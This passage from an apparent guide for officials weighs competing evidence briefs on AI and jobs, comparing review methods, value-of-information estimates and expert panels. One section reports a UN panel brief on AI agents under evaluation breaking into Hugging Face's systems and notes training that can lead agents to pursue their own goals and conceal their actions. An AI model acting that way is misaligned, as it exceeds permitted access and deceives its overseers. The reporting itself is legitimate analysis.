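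Pielke suggests that an administration seriously interested in dissent would have acknowledged the competing views and asked the experts to work out together where they agreed and disagreed, as part of the regular national climate assessment. That is closer to a joint test by opponents than to a red team, and it would have been slower. Wright had a deadline to meet, and in emails that the Environmental Defense Fund published, a political appointee told Wright's group to expect an "interim/rushed" deadline from EPA.

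### What critics miss

Critics find errors more easily than omissions. Anyone who opens the source can spot a miscopied number, but a critic notices a missing study only if she already knows about it or goes looking. Poldrack noticed missing papers because he works in the same field as Wessel, and the climate response could point to the missing effects on crops because its contributors included specialists in many subjects. The official can ask at least one critic to search for eligible studies before reading the brief, and can recruit another from the opposing side, who will probably know the studies that count against the brief.

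Someone judging a brief can also estimate how many faults remain after review. Suppose two critics work separately, one finds ten faults, the other finds eight, and four faults are on both lists. The second critic caught 40% of the first critic's faults, so the second critic's eight are probably about 40% of all the faults, which puts the total at about 20. Together the critics found 14, so about six remain. The true number is probably higher, because both critics will tend to find the easy faults and miss the hard ones. The estimate also leaves out faults that nobody knows to look for, such as the omission of an unpublished study. If the critics discuss the brief before they write their lists, the estimate isn't valid.

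The official also can't learn what is true from a list of faults alone. Suppose the critics show that the alarmed brief's forecast of job losses rests on a bad source. She can delete the forecast, but she still doesn't know how many jobs will go, and the right number could be higher or lower than the one she deleted. If only the reassuring brief's number is left, she may start to trust it merely because no one attacked it as hard. She can ask every critic to write, beside each serious fault, the figure or sentence they would put in its place and how sure they are of it, as Righetti's reviewers did. Some critics will answer that the evidence doesn't support any figure, and she should include that in her advice to the minister too.

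## Choosing and combining the procedures

Systematic review, adversarial collaboration and red-team review catch different faults. An official checking two briefs will rarely have the time or money to use all three.

| | Systematic review | Adversarial collaboration | Red-team review |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it catches best | Studies that an author left out | Disagreement over what would count as evidence | Errors in one particular document |
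| Time | Six months to over a year, less if the team skips steps | Days for a joint statement, months for a joint test, sometimes years | One to four weeks |
| Cost | Months of work by several people | Both parties' hours, an arbiter and perhaps new data | A few thousand dollars (the trial on one manuscript cost $1,660) |
| Skills | Searching databases, appraising studies, statistics | Negotiating, and stating an opponent's view fairly | Knowledge of the subject, the statistics and the policy |
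| How an interested party could capture it | Write the inclusion rules so that awkward studies don't qualify | Pick a weak opponent, or keep control of the data | Appoint critics who all think alike, or send them after only one brief |

Any of the three can also be used to delay a decision, so before commissioning anything, the official should get the minister to set the decision date and say what will happen if the review isn't finished by then.

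If there is time to combine the procedures, the two opponents should first agree on the question, the outcomes and the rules for including studies. Reviewers then search under those rules, which makes it hard for either side to call the result rigged. Finally, critics attack the draft before the minister sees it. If the critics went first, they would spend their time on a brief that the review would then replace.

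### Five questions to ask first

1. Can the government cheaply undo the decision? If so, it can often decide now and review the evidence while the policy runs.
2. How long is there, and what does waiting cost? A deadline within a month leaves room for a red-team review and for reading what expert panels have already written, but not much else.
3. Would any likely answer change the decision? The official can write down what she would recommend if a review favoured the alarmed brief, the reassuring brief or neither. If she writes the same thing each time, she should skip the review.
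4. Are there enough comparable studies? If so, a systematic review is worth considering. If not, she needs a structured account of the few studies that exist, or estimates from experts.
5. Are the parties willing? If they are, they can look for a crux that they can test before the deadline. If one refuses, a red-team review is the fallback.

The fourth question is harder than it looks. Lichtenberg's Fortune article *'We are driving in the fog'* (2026) describes a comparison by Torsten Slok, Apollo's chief economist, of five measures of how exposed jobs are to AI. Two use records of what people do with Claude and with Microsoft's Copilot. The others use experts' ratings of job skills, ChatGPT's ratings of its own usefulness, and mentions of AI skills in job advertisements. The five measures differ most for the jobs that people most often call at risk, such as telemarketers, tax preparers and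 writers. Of ten studies of "exposed" jobs, only two or three might therefore measure the same thing, and a reviewer who pooled all ten would be averaging different quantities.

On some topics a systematic search isn't practical yet. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) appraises research on whether AI agents have properties that could lead to people losing control of them. It uses studies picked by hand from existing surveys and online searches. It argues that this literature is small, changes quickly and consists mostly of preprints and reports that no database indexes consistently, so a keyword search would return many irrelevant papers and miss many relevant ones.

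That is a good reason not to rely on keywords, but the authors also gave priority to studies that had influenced debate about AI safety. This creates the same problem as TechEquity's choice of studies that the press had covered, because dull results rarely influence debate. An official can use such a paper to learn how strong the best-known evidence is, but not how often researchers looked for a dangerous property and failed to find it.

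### What more review is worth

The value of more review is roughly the chance that it changes the decision, times the loss avoided if it does, minus the resources the review uses and the harm caused by delay. These inputs are guesses, but they are often good enough to rule out some options.

Suppose the minister's budget closes in ten days. Wage insurance would cost 60 million a year for three years, and the government could cancel it after the first. The official leans towards recommending it. She thinks there is a 70% chance that it works and produces a net benefit of 30 million a year, and a 30% chance that it doesn't and loses 20 million a year. Its expected net benefit is therefore 15 million a year (0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 20).

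| Option (amounts in millions) | Chance of stopping a scheme that doesn't work | Loss avoided | Cost of review | Cost of delay | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team review within the ten days | 5% | 60 | 0.02 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Systematic review first, launch a year late | 15% | 40 | 0.15 | 15 | −9.2 |
| Launch now, systematic review during the first year | 15% | 40 | 0.15 | 0 | 5.9 |

The same systematic review is worth 15 million more if the scheme is already running while the reviewers work, because a year's delay costs 15 million. Even a perfect review wouldn't justify waiting, since it would stop the scheme 30% of the time and save 12 million on average.

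Two corrections lower these estimates. Critics can be wrong, and a 1% chance that they talk the minister out of a scheme that works would cost 0.9 million (0.01 × 90), leaving the red-team review worth about 2.1 million. Governments also find it hard to take away money that people already receive. If the minister would act on a bad result only half the time, the review during the first year is worth 2.9 million instead of 5.9 million. The official should still recommend both reviews, and should ask the minister to commit publicly to a date for reconsidering the scheme.

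She could spend two days on the claim tables, then four having three critics read both briefs separately, two on the authors' replies and the arbiter's grades, and two writing the note. There is no time for an adversarial collaboration, but she can phone both authors and ask what number of claims, or what change in claimants' earnings, would change their minds about the scheme.

In the second case, an education agency is considering a non-cancellable five-year contract for AI tutoring software. It has a year and a budget of 1 million for the review. The agency thinks there is a 40% chance that the software won't improve exam results, which would waste 300 million. A teachers' union opposes the contract, the vendor defends it, and both are willing to take part in a test. Waiting would do no harm, because the contract would start next school year anyway.

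| Step (amounts in millions) | Extra chance of stopping a bad contract | Loss avoided | Cost | Extra value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic review, under rules that both parties accept | 15% | 300 | 0.3 | 44.7 |
| Joint test in sixty schools, chosen at random for the software or not | 12% | 300 | 0.6 | 35.4 |
| Red-team review of the final advice | 3% | 300 | 0.05 | 9.0 |

The second column shows only the chance that each step adds to the steps before it. On its own, the joint test might have had a 20% chance of stopping a bad contract, but the review would already have caught some of those cases. Adding up the stand-alone figures would count those cases twice, which can easily make a research programme look better than it is.

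Here the agency should do all three, and time is a tighter constraint than money. The union and the vendor could spend the first two months agreeing on the exam, the length of the trial and what each result would commit them to. The review and the school trial could then overlap, leaving the last two months for critics.

If the contract put only 3 million at risk, the joint test would lose money (0.12 × 3 = 0.36 million, against a cost of 0.6 million). The review would gain 0.15 million. The red-team review would gain only 0.04 million, and a small error in the guesses would turn that gain into a loss. An agency making a small purchase should read an existing review and check the vendor's main citations.

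People who commission research tend to overestimate the chance that it will change anything. The official can check her estimate by asking how often earlier reviews in her department changed a recommendation. The calculation also leaves out other users. If ten school systems face the same choice, a published review could be worth paying for even if none of them would gain enough to buy it alone.

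### Standing expert assessments

A fourth option is to read what an expert panel has already written. Two panels cover AI broadly. More than thirty people wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with advice from over 100 experts, and it makes no policy recommendations. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to review a draft. Civil society groups and AI companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, also reviewed it, but the writers decided which comments to accept.

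The *International AI Safety Report* relies on its writers' judgement to choose sources and doesn't require peer review. The criteria in an earlier version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), cover originality, use of the existing literature and fair treatment of objections, but not study design, and another team applying them could choose different sources. The report is therefore a valuable expert reading of the field, but an official can't check its selection of sources as she could check a systematic review's.

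The other is the UN's scientific panel, whose July 2026 preliminary report listed AI's effects on the labour market among the subjects on which the evidence is still too thin for confident findings. An official can use that judgement the same afternoon. If either brief on wage insurance claims that researchers agree about AI and jobs, it overstates its case.

On 21 September, the panel released its latest output, a short brief on one incident. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the United Nations press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel found that stopping the incident does not guarantee that people can reliably control AI agents. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it doesn't treat uncertainty about whether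 one will happen as reassurance.

Advocates on both sides can quote the press release. A campaigner could use the line that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", and a company could use the panel's refusal to predict a severe loss of control. The release also includes two lessons that call for different remedies. One is that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked, which better security could fix. The other is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal their actions, which better security would only contain. An official should read the brief itself to see how much evidence the panel has for each lesson.

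Faster reporting leaves less time for scrutiny. Oweke explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the panel reports every year, while the IPCC takes six to seven years over each assessment, and that thematic briefs like the September one get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, also notes that the panel's leaders must write its rules of procedure themselves, and that four of its forty members work mainly for big American technology companies. The panel published the September brief as an "advance unedited version", so anyone citing it should mention that status and check for a later version.

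Tucker and colleagues asked whether governments would filter the panel's findings, as they do when they approve the IPCC's summaries line by line. According to the September release, the findings are not subject to UN review or approval, which partly answers the question. That leaves their other requests open, including a published method for handling disagreement and a standing committee on conflicts of interest.

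The *International AI Safety Report* and the UN panel overlap, so citing both doesn't give an author two independent sources. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel, two other panel members were senior advisers to the report, and the panel cites the report. Both sources also go out of date. In February 2026 the report estimated that AI agents could reliably complete programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, and by December agents were often finishing tasks that take a day or more. The UN panel plans its first comprehensive report for 2027.

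### Whether to seek consensus

Bommasani thinks such assessments leave a gap. Many people produce evidence on AI and a few institutions now synthesise it, but he found no real mechanism for forming scientific consensus on AI policy. He calls the *International AI Safety Report* the best synthesis available, though he helped to write it. It took over a hundred people many months to produce, so he doesn't think they should also try to broker agreement.

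He wants NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, to do it, starting with a year-round working group, a dedicated track for papers, and debates with surveys before and after. His model is the IPCC, whose authors meet repeatedly and reach agreement by argument, without voting. Where they can't agree, they describe the alternatives and use standard terms tied to numerical likelihoods. He suggests beginning with technical questions, such as which tests of AI models policymakers should trust.

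The UN panel, which did not exist when Bommasani wrote, now does part of this work. It describes its report as a "broad consensus among its members", none of whom has to endorse every point. But broad agreement among forty people doesn't show that the field agrees, and the panel hasn't said how much agreement it requires.

There is a good case against seeking consensus at all. Bommasani reports the criticism that the IPCC, in seeking agreement, favours quantified, expected outcomes because experts can agree on those, and so plays down extreme possibilities. He adds that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. This is a serious problem for a minister, because a small chance of a very large loss can be enough to justify acting, and a consensus statement that left it out would omit the evidence the decision depends on. Others doubt that AI researchers can agree on anything important. Bommasani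 replies that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently at first, and that people who differ about risk can still agree on how to measure it.

Experts can also agree on something too general to guide policy. In July 2026 more than 200 economists signed a statement called "We Must Act Now". According to Lichtenberg, the signatories include Daron Acemoglu, a prominent sceptic about AI's effect on productivity, and Erik Brynjolfsson, who has said that many of Acemoglu's projections puzzle him. Both could sign because the statement warns that AI may transform the economy and calls for better understanding and institutions, but doesn't choose a policy. Citing it as support for wage insurance would therefore be a misuse. An official should ask any panel what its members all accept, how widely their views range, and why some dissent.

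### How officials read evidence

Readers can draw the wrong conclusions from even a sound synthesis. Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville ran experiments with policymakers, practitioners and researchers at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops (*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, 2023). Participants changed their estimates more when a study's results were better than expected than when they were worse. They also paid too little attention to how uncertain the results were.

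A confidence interval in brackets probably won't convey the uncertainty. The official can state the consequences instead: "At the low end of the range, the scheme loses 20 million a year." She should also put the least welcome finding near the top, where an optimistic reader is less likely to skip it.

In *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact* (2024), Mattie Toma and Elizabeth Bell found that the value US government policymakers put on a programme rose much less than in proportion to its impact. Two simple aids made their valuations more responsive to impact. One showed two programmes side by side, and the other converted the total cost into a yearly cost for each person affected.

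If 20,000 people would claim wage insurance, it would cost 3,000 per person each year. The official could show this beside a hiring subsidy for first jobs that costs 45 million a year and reaches 9,000 people, or 5,000 per person. The comparison also needs a line on effects, because the programme that costs more per person may do much more for each one. Neither experiment concerned AI, and people may choose differently when spending a real budget than when answering researchers' questions.

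### A template for the note

The note fits on one page if most answers take no more than two sentences. The example uses the invented wage-insurance scheme.

| Heading | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and deadline | What the minister has to decide, and by when | Whether to fund wage insurance in the budget that closes on 14 March |
| Recommendation | One option, and how to undo it | Fund it for three years, and decide by next March whether to cancel |
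| Alternatives, side by side | Yearly cost per person and likely effect | Wage insurance: 3,000 each, for people who lost a job. Hiring subsidy: 5,000 each, for people seeking a first one |
| Least welcome finding | The strongest evidence against the recommendation | Most evidence on AI concerns reduced hiring, which this scheme doesn't insure |
| What the evidence supports | Each key claim, with its certainty and what the ends of the range would mean | The scheme may raise claimants' earnings (low certainty). If it doesn't, it loses 20 million a year |
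| What the briefs still dispute | Whether they differ over facts, forecasts or values | A forecast: how many people will lose jobs to AI by 2030 |
| What would change this advice | A figure, a date and who will check it | Fewer than 8,000 claims by December, which the statistics office will count |
| Who checked it | Names, interests, the date, and what nobody checked | Three critics, with their interests attached. Nobody checked the forecasts beyond 2028 |
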